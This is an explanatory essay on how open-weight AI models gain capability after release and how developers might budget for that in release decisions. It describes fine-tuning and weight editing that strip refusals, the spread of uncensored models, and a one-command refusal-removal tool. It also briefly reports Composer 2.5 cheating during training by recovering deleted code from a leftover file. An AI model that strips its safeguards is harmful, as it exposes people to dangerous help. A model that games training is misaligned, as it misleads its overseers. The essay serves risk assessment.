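# How open-weight release decisions allow for capability added after release

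## How an open-weight model can become more capable after release

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights until it predicts that text well. The weights then hold whatever the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from open source, which would also mean publishing the training data and the full code. Most "open" AI releases leave those out, but this matters little to someone who wants to change a model, because training is the expensive part and the weights are its result.

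Publishing a model's weights has benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records anywhere, researchers can study its internals, and speakers of a small language can adapt it to their needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, sets out these benefits before turning to the risks. But once the weights are published, the developer no longer controls what others do with the model.

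In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. A few months later, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases and reports over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. OpenAI could make the model harder to find by taking down the download page, but it cannot change or recall the copies people already have.

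The developer also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, where filters can block them and staff can spot patterns of abuse. A downloaded model runs on someone else's computer, and that computer's owner can switch off any filter that came with the model. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but this helps only those who install it, and people who benefit from the flaw have no reason to. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

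### The routes by which a released model changes

A post-release enhancement is any gain in what a model can do that comes after its weights are published. A downstream modifier is a person or company, other than the original developer, that changes the model. The methods of enhancing a model differ considerably in type and cost.

The easiest way to make an open-weight model more capable after release is to remove its refusals. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, but Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo this training. Casper and colleagues report that modifiers have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller, chosen set of data, specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless material for an ordinary purpose can also weaken refusals by accident. Developers sometimes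 remove refusals deliberately for testing and call the result a helpful-only version.

Fine-tuning can also make a model better in one domain. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models to match medical terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs of disease, with their identifiers. How fast a model learned a pair depended heavily on whether it had partial knowledge of the pair beforehand.

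In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used this method on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi further on a large body of code, then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, and the score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3. Cursor later built a stronger model from the same Kimi checkpoint, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president who put the base model's share of the total computation behind Composer 2 at about a quarter, which means Cursor used roughly three times as much computation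 as the base model had taken.

Tools can extend a model without changing its weights, though some training helps the model use them. An early example in the survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is WebGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer factual questions by browsing the web and citing what it found. Tools matter for safety because they can supply knowledge that the developer deliberately left out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the training data to keep a model from learning about biological threats. The model could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a paper or textbook containing the answer.

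Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure for working in steps. For example, it might split a large task into parts and hand each to a separate copy of the model. The same weights can score differently in different scaffolding. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software bugs, while the unmodified model scored 65.1 in Cursor's scaffolding. Some of that gap may come from differences in prompts or settings.

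A user can also let the model compute for longer on each question, by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, or by making it reason at greater length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model already public, on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Then, whenever the model tried to stop thinking, they blocked it and appended the word "Wait". On a 30-problem mathematics competition, fine-tuning raised the score from 26.7% to 50%, and the forced extra thinking raised it to 56.7%, a gain of two more problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) is sceptical of the gain from extra thinking, because most of the published curve of score against thinking time comes from cutting the model's thinking short, and little from extending it.

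Merging combines the weights of two related models arithmetically. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes merging two published DeepSeek models into DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which has the reasoning ability of one and the answering style of the other. Distillation trains one model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek (2025) trained several smaller models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1, and they then outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models. The stronger model need not be open. The 1,000 worked examples in s1 came from Gemini, which Google offers only as a hosted model, so people can keep improving a released model with the output of hosted models that appear after it.

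### Unlocking ability and adding it

Some of these routes, such as removing refusals, bring out what a model could already do. Others, such as giving it a document it has never seen, add something it lacked. Training is harder to classify. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a test based on "accessible support", meaning the behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts and computation. Under this test, training that makes those behaviours more reliable brings out existing ability, while training that enlarges the set adds new ability.

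Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning that holds the model close to its original behaviour. The best model such training can reach gives an answer y the probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the original model's probability for that answer, R(y) is the reward, and β sets how tightly training ties the new model to the old. Training multiplies what was there. Suppose a correct answer starts out a thousand times less likely than a wrong one and the reward term favours it by a factor of a thousand; after training the two are equally likely. If the correct answer starts at a trillion to one against, the same training leaves it at a billion to one, and in practice nobody will ever see it. To get there the modifier needs a source of new behaviour, such as search, tools, interaction with an environment or examples from a better model. The name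 of the training method settles nothing, since fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add ability and reinforcement learning may only sharpen it.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a language model, meaning that it concentrates the model on solutions it already had. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) cites several studies for the view that it adds no new knowledge or reasoning, but Cursor's report has evidence against this view. If training only sharpened the model, its average score should rise while its best-of-K score (the share of problems it solves at least once in K attempts) stayed flat. In Cursor's run, both rose. This doesn't quite refute the sharpening view, because the model may already have been able to produce the new solutions before training, but too rarely for them to appear in K attempts. The distinction hardly matters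 for a release decision, because users still gain in practice if they can now find solutions that nobody could find before.

It matters how much training a capability requires. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much usable information training adds to a model. They add up the model's error, in bits, on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the finished model's expected error on the same number of fresh examples. The remainder is small when the model already had the ability and large when training had to teach it. In the experiments in *Bits That Count*, a single example sometimes unlocked a large part of a model's eventual performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters,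 in models with billions, could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

Donoway and colleagues argue that the difference between a hidden ability and a missing one matters for safety. Both can produce the same test score, but a person with little money or data may be able to bring out a hidden ability. Teaching a missing one takes more information and is easier to predict.

### What a test before release has to measure

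Many developers base their safety policies on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards or a halt to release. Thresholds usually cover domains such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Evaluators test whether a model has reached a threshold, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out the model's full ability. Under-elicitation makes the test understate what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited that capability.

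An open-weight model exactly as published is the wrong version to test. Most people will use that version, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many of them have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But thresholds exist because of the few who have both. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge may show only that the refusals work, and those few users will remove the refusals first. Users with the incentive but not the skill can rely on others, because one competent team can modify the model and publish the result, although the largest models still take costly hardware to run.

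According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), even determined attempts to prompt a released model into misbehaving give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, because an attacker who holds the weights can also change the model itself. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), worst-case assessment likewise requires analysis of malicious fine-tuning. However, Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, and knew of one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

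### Three parts of the allowance

A developer that accepts this argument has to assume that the model will improve beyond what the developer's tests showed, by an amount called the enhancement allowance. The allowance has three parts, which require different evidence.

One source of capability gains after release is ability that the model already had on the day of release and that evaluators would have found if they had used known methods well. Better testing reduces how much they miss. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release".

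Others can also add capability to an open-weight model after release using today's methods. Cursor trained Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with its own data and a great deal of computation, so Moonshot could have tested Kimi K2.5 carefully without finding the capability that Cursor added. A developer can measure some of this potential gain by doing further training itself before release, within the limits of its budget and expertise. That training will also bring out abilities the model already had but ordinary tests missed, so a developer that estimates missed and added capability separately and then sums them risks counting the same gain twice.

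The last part is what future methods will add. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct came out in 2024, and Muennighoff and colleagues published their method in January 2025, so no evaluator could have applied it before the release. A developer can only estimate this part by extrapolating from how much earlier models gained. To address this problem, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" in 2023, with protective measures that start below the level of capability thought to be dangerous.

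The developer of a hosted model faces the same uncertainty, but when a new method appears it can re-test the model, tighten the filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. Its guess about future methods therefore has to hold only until the next test. A developer that publishes weights has to make that guess once, before release, and it has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Hosting is still imperfect protection, as Tse and colleagues point out that customers have used hosted fine-tuning services to override safeguards.

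## Deciding whose improvements to count and for how long

The size of the enhancement allowance depends on who modifies the model. A student with one rented processor and a company with a thousand will get different results from the same weights. So before testing, a developer has to assume how much skill, data, money and time the people changing the model will have. It also has to decide how many years of their work to count.

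### Four tiers of actor

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers use public fine-tuning software and have the computing power of a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise and private data, along with money and computing power on the scale of a model developer's.

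A company that hosts its model can treat these groups separately, because it can accept some customers and turn others away. Publishing the weights gives everyone access, and ordinary users can then download versions that a professional team has modified, so Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between tiers more important than any one tier.

People already remove safeguards from open-weight models on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. Only 24% of producers made both originals and compressed copies. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, and those copies stay up if the site removes the originals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted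 11,598 uncensored models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, though a few popular models may account for much of that average.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the removal of refusals, which is cheap. We can't infer from it whether a team that had spent a million dollars teaching a model dangerous biology would publish the result. A state laboratory probably wouldn't. The developer therefore has to consider how willing modifiers are to publish, as well as how capable they are. If a capability threshold concerns help to novices, the relevant modifier is the most capable one who will publish. If it concerns help to expert teams, the improvements those teams make for their own use count too, even if they never publish them.

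The cost of hardware limits how far a modified model spreads, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But someone with the hardware can sell access to others. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it, though that model has 24 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

### The adversary OpenAI assumed

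Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data in the harmful domain, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This adversary lacks the expertise and computation to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That condition makes sense because anyone who could build an equal model would gain little from downloading this one.

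This adversary is much more capable than the novices in OpenAI's biology threshold, which a model reaches if it gives them meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which they say helps them estimate the upper bound on what novices could gain. That upper bound is more realistic than it looks, because a novice could download a model that an expert had trained and republished.

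Thinking Machines, another AI company, allowed for less modification when it released its Inkling models in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that it fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous capabilities. The document describes no training to make the models better at biology or hacking, and doesn't specify the modifier's budget, skill level or time. In Tse and colleagues' terms, a skilled developer could remove refusals, while OpenAI's adversary is at least a professional team. Both companies concluded that release would add little risk, but they based this on different assumptions about what a modifier would do.

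### The company that retrains and republishes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and asked the company to spell out its assumptions about computation, expertise and data. OpenAI answered but, according to a footnote in the review, did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI's definition allowed, who might raise the model's dangerous capabilities on purpose or by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then releases the weights for others to use.

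There is a decent case for leaving the start-up out. An experiment needs a budget, and OpenAI could imitate a richer adversary only by spending more. The start-up also makes its own release decision, and it knows better than OpenAI what it has trained the model to do. The more training it adds, the less the result depends on gpt-oss. At some point it could have started from another model and got much the same result.

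However, a start-up that wants a better laboratory assistant may never test for weapons knowledge. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that dangerous capability can arise as a by-product of training for ordinary science. METR's example is also not unusual. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models made by continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of text) accounted for 16% of downloads on Hugging Face, and models modified two or more times accounted for 7%. Those shares don't show how much anyone spent, but Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 shows that a modifier may use more computation than the original developer.

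OpenAI's definition also leaves out actors whose budgets exceed seven figures but who wouldn't build their own model. A company with $30 million to spend is over that limit, but it might still be unable to build a model like gpt-oss, or see no point in trying when it can download one. The reason for ignoring people who can build their own model doesn't apply to this company. Tse and colleagues' framework would count it, because the framework covers what a well-resourced actor could extract.

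The exclusion is a reasonable limit on one experiment but a poor limit on the allowance, because a developer that can't afford to imitate the start-up can still train at several smaller budgets, measure how fast capability rises, and extrapolate.

Testing several budgets is still worthwhile. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which studies defences against harmful fine-tuning, notes that the developer fixes the defence before release, while the attacker chooses the training budget afterwards. It repeats earlier advice to double the length of an attack and check that its success doesn't rise. The same check works here. If capability is still rising at the end of the budget, the result reflects the budget as much as the model. For some changes, money is hardly a constraint. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they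 find it unclear whether difficulty obtaining training data holds attackers back.

### Describing the actor before the test

Few developers describe their assumed adversary as fully as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. In the most specific policy, the start-up Magic assumes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computation. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and several describe no actor. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such policies.

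Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning falls in the band from $1 million to $10 million. Zhang based the bands partly on what real attackers have spent. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Very few of those groups could have paid for the training OpenAI simulated, but they could have downloaded a model someone else had trained that way.

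The scheme separates qualities that Tse and colleagues' tiers combine. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who has expertise, access to a university laboratory and months to work, but little money and only basic experience with AI. No single tier fits this person well. Zhang also wants developers to fix the profile before they test, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's analysis plan in advance. This would stop a developer from choosing a weaker adversary after seeing the scores.

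For open weights, the scheme needs one profile for the person who modifies the model and another for the person who uses it. Zhang suggests matching the elicitation to the actor's technical skill, with clever prompts for a beginner and fine-tuning for an expert. This would understate the danger from the microbiologist, because an expert elsewhere may already have fine-tuned the model and published it. Zhang's time attribute also doesn't tell a developer how long to count improvements. It measures how long an attacker pursues a plan, and its top level starts at six months, whereas a released model may keep improving for years.

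### What counts as foreseeable

It sounds fair to hold a developer responsible only for foreseeable improvements, but the word can mean several things.

The narrowest allowance for capability added after release covers known methods at today's cost. A developer can test these methods directly, and a sceptic can check the result. But the costs start to change as soon as the model is released.

A broader reading covers known methods as they become easier to use. For example, 10a Labs reports that removing a model's refusals generally took working knowledge of models' internals until November 2025. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command, which made an existing method available to people with less skill. Production of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The growing supply of open-weight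 models may explain part of the rise, but the tool accounted for over half of the new uncensored models in its first month.

Falling computing prices are easier to allow for. If the price of a given amount of training falls by a factor *f* each year, then a modifier who spends *B* dollars *T* years after release gets what

B × fᵀ

dollars would buy on release day. Suppose prices halve every year, so that *f* is 2. A team with $1 million two years from now can then do what costs $4 million today, and a developer can test for that team by spending $4 million before release. There is no such exchange rate for skill or data, although both get easier to obtain as newer models write code and training examples.

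The broadest reading includes methods invented only after a model's release, as s1 was for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Casper and colleagues call such untapped potential a "capability overhang" and say that researchers don't understand it well for open-weight models. Counting unknown methods is reasonable because a developer can foresee that some will appear, even if it can't say what they will be. Leaving them out assumes that research stops on release day. The allowance should include them as an estimate, separate from anything the developer measured.

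### How far ahead to look

The simplest horizon is a fixed period, such as one or two years from release. Developers have some evidence of how much models have gained over periods of that length, and outsiders can later check whether the allowance was large enough. But the copies remain available after the period ends, and people can keep improving them. A developer could also pick a short period so that the model passes.

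Another option is to count improvements until the model is obsolete, on the grounds that people will then stop improving it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 1.5 years after for those from 2023. The period for which use stayed above half its peak shrank by about 23% with each release year. The figures for recent models may be somewhat too short because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, but the trend held when the analysis was limited to models above a minimum age.

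These figures only loosely support a horizon of a few years. Scientists often switch to a better model when one appears, but someone planning an attack only needs a model that is good enough, and may prefer an old one that runs on cheap hardware. For a release decision, it is more useful to call a model obsolete once people can download another that gives the same dangerous help. But each release could then be used to excuse the one before it, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases that each looked acceptable.

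The last option is to set no end date, because released weights stay available indefinitely. This is right for the removal of refusals, which a developer should assume happens immediately and permanently. It stops being useful when applied to every kind of improvement. Given enough years of cheaper training and new methods, someone could push almost any model past almost any threshold, unless the model is so small that its ability levels off first. Nearly every model would therefore fail the test, so it couldn't help a developer choose between them.

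A fixed horizon therefore seems the most workable, provided it is at least as long as the model is likely to stay among the strongest available for download. Defences also improve over that period, and Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes. Tse and colleagues would judge society's resilience at the time of release. Their rule is more cautious when the allowance extends years ahead, because the developer counts future gains in capability without relying on defences that don't exist yet.

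An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer won't release a model that could score 60 or more on a test of dangerous capability. Its model scores 54 after $1 million of adversarial fine-tuning, and each doubling of that budget adds 2 points. Training prices halve every year, and new methods add another 2 points a year.

| Assumed modifier | What the developer counts | Estimated score | Result |
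|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled developer with about $30,000 | Known methods at release-day prices | 44 | Pass |
| Expert team with $1 million | Known methods at release-day prices | 54 | Pass |
| Expert team with $1 million | Known methods, two years of falling prices | 58 | Pass |
| Expert team with $1 million | Two years of falling prices and new methods | 62 | Fail |
| Expert team with $1 million | Known methods, four years of falling prices | 62 | Fail |
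| Company with $32 million that republishes | Known methods at release-day prices | 64 | Fail |

The weights are the same in every row. A real curve would be less regular, and the yearly gain from new methods is the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

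## How large the gains after training have been

The growth rates in that example were invented. Measurements of real gains after training go back several years and mostly cover mathematics, programming and question answering. They are hard to compare because 10 points on one test can take far more effort than 10 points on another. An allowance based on past gains therefore needs a common unit.

### Compute-equivalent gain

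Davidson and colleagues proposed such a unit in December 2023. Training a model with more computation improves it at most tasks, so they measure an enhancement by the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C

where C is the computation that went into the model's training, and C′ is what a similar model would need to match the enhanced model's score without the enhancement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations solves 40% of the problems in a test, and a new scaffold raises this to 54%. If a similar model without the scaffold needs 5 × 10²⁴ operations to solve 54%, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

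Often nobody has trained that larger model, so researchers estimate C′ from the trend in the models that do exist. If ten times more training adds *s* points to a score, an enhancement that adds *g* points has a compute-equivalent gain of about

10^(g/s)

In the example, *g* is 14, and if *s* is 20, the gain is 5. On a test where ten times more training adds only 5 points, the same 14 points would give a gain of about 630. That gain is larger because extra training raises scores less on that test, not because the enhancement is more powerful.

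The agent program LATS, running on GPT-3.5, scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent program on a test of multi-step questions. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took roughly ten times more training compute, had added only 15 points. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that LATS improved performance as much as increasing training compute about 400 times. On a programming test, they could establish only that the equivalent increase was more than 10 times.

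### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement had outscored a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training computation as a lower bound on the gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a specially trained copy of it picked the best. Together they outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train.

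They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
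| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing between answers | Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues conclude from the survey that some enhancements match 5 to 20 times more training at under 1% of its cost. Some enhancements also raise the cost of each answer, but this deters misuse less than it deters commercial use. Paying 200 times more per answer would ruin most chatbot businesses, but someone who needs a single answer can easily afford it.

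The individual estimates are shaky. The figure for step-by-step reasoning came from comparing models of different sizes in one family. The largest was trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than it should have been, which made the gain look bigger. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they got much lower numbers. Researchers also tend to publish results from the tests on which their method does best. For many agent scaffolds there is no meaningful ratio, because a language model alone can't browse the web or run code, however much it is trained.

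These figures are also dated, because they describe models such as GPT-3, which had not been trained to reason step by step and had little training in following instructions. Developers now train models to do both before release, so a developer releasing a reasoning model today shouldn't count those gains again when estimating what could be added after release.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published a more direct measurement of how much a model can still improve after its developer has trained it well. METR collected 195 tasks for AI agents, such as repairing a broken server, building a small web service, and answering difficult science questions using a browser. Only two of the tasks were hacking exercises, and both were very easy.

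METR ran successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffolding. The raw model, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR's best agent gained about as much when it ran on GPT-4 instead of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

METR then tried to improve the agent itself by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing and editing files. It also trained another copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. METR also tested two popular agent programs, and both did worse than its own simplest one, so extra scaffolding can make a model less capable.

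These results suggest that a tester who has only the raw model should allow for a gain about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. If the developer has already trained the model competently as an agent, modest further work seems to add much less, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

That smaller margin is the less reliable of the two for open weights, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which supported training the model to imitate examples but not reinforcement learning. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do both. The 26-point figure may be too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model and chose tasks that it expected to show differences between these agents.

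### A forecast of ten times a year

Neither study shows how fast gains accumulate after release. Also in March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They were interested in models whose weights are published or stolen. They started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, added more enhancements, dated each one, and lowered the gain assigned to any that helped with only a few kinds of task.

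They then had to combine the gains. Multiplying them all together would overstate the total, because many enhancements do the same job. Instead they used the formula

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × …

where C₀ is the largest gain from any type of enhancement, C₁ is the next largest, and so on. M sets how well the types combine. If M is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if it is 0, only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6. Gains of 100, 10 and 10 would then combine to about 900 instead of 10,000.

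With that choice, the total compute-equivalent gain grew about tenfold a year. Varying M between 0.3 and 0.8 produced growth of about 4 to 40 times a year. Over two years, that compounds to between about 16 and 1,600 times, a range far too wide to base a release decision on.

Lifland and colleagues call M arbitrary and the "average task" ill-defined, and their main conclusion is that the data are insufficient. Two other problems matter especially for open weights. People used more computation on enhancements over time, so some of the growth reflects that extra computation rather than better methods. The trend also combines results from many different models, while a developer needs to know how much one fixed set of weights will improve. Gains on a single model must eventually run out. As Lifland and colleagues point out, it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it matched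 GPT-4 at competitive programming.

The forecast could also be too low, because it excludes any enhancement that costs more than 10% as much as the original training. Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 wouldn't count, since it took about three times the computation used to train the base model. Lifland and colleagues recommend experiments that hold the model fixed, and they suggest forecasting test scores without converting them into training computation.

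### Reasoning added by outsiders

Nobody has run those experiments systematically, but people who modify open-weight models have done something similar. The best-documented case is Qwen2.5-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Several teams trained it to reason at length, and most reported scores on AIME 2024, the 30-problem mathematics competition that Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects the later results.

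| Model | Further training | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None after release | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | 47.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 worked examples, plus forced extra thinking | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Training by DeepSeek on the output of R1 | 72.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning by another team, starting from DeepSeek's distilled model | 79.7% |

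The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek started from the raw version of the model, Muennighoff and colleagues started from the version trained to follow instructions, and the teams may have run the test differently. But these differences can't explain a rise of 53 points in less than a year.

Much of the gain depended on R1, a model that didn't exist when Qwen2.5 came out and that DeepSeek published only in January 2025. Reinforcement learning alone took the raw Qwen model to 47.0%, while training it to imitate R1 took it to 72.6%. How far a released model improves therefore depends partly on the quality of later models it can be trained to imitate, which its developer can't control.

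A model can evidently gain from a method that became known only after its release. These Qwen models may have already seen examples of this kind of reasoning in their training data, in which case outsiders were only reviving something the models had learned. DeepSeek therefore tested Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, well above both its own instruction-following version and GPT-4o.

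Other teams then trained DeepSeek's distilled models further. The table shows the best result the survey lists for each of three model sizes, and the share of previously failed problems that the extra training fixed.

| Distilled model | Before | After | Points gained | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 43.1% | 14.2 | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 69.8% | 14.3 | 32% |
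| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 79.7% | 7.1 | 26% |

The largest model gained only half as many points as the smaller ones, but it also had the fewest problems left to solve, and further training fixed about the same share of them as it did for the smaller models. A small rise near the top of a test can be a considerable improvement, so a developer should measure gains on a test that is still hard for its model.

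The results also depended heavily on who did the training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the survey lists three attempts, which gained 3.6, 8.1 and 14.3 points. A developer that tried only the weakest of these recipes would have seen a quarter of the best one's gain.

### Retraining for one kind of work

In a more recent case, Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model. Its score on CursorBench, Cursor's own set of programming tasks, rose by 25.3 points. Cursor also ran both versions on two public tests in its own scaffolding. The score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

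Moonshot had reported higher starting scores, 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Against those baselines, retraining added 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The measured gains from the same training therefore ranged from less than 1 point to 25 points, depending on the test and the baseline.

The largest gain came on CursorBench, the test closest to what Cursor had trained the model to do. Its tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and Cursor trained the model with the same tools it would use in the test. The result may therefore overstate the gain in general programming ability. It is probably still the most relevant of the three for a release decision, because someone who retrains a model to do harm will also concentrate on the task they care about and won't mind if the model improves less elsewhere.

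After retraining, the model scored 61.3 on CursorBench, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. One company's work brought a downloadable model close to the best hosted models of the time in a single field.

Composer 2.5, Cursor's later model from the same weights, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Scores from this kind of training warrant some caution because models also learn to cheat. During training, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover file instead of working out the solution. Cursor caught this and similar cases, but a team that checks less carefully could mistake such tricks for skill.

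### What removing safeguards reveals

All these gains added ability or made it more reliable, whereas removing a model's safeguards brings out what it could already do. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the models' refusals either by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples or by editing the weights directly.

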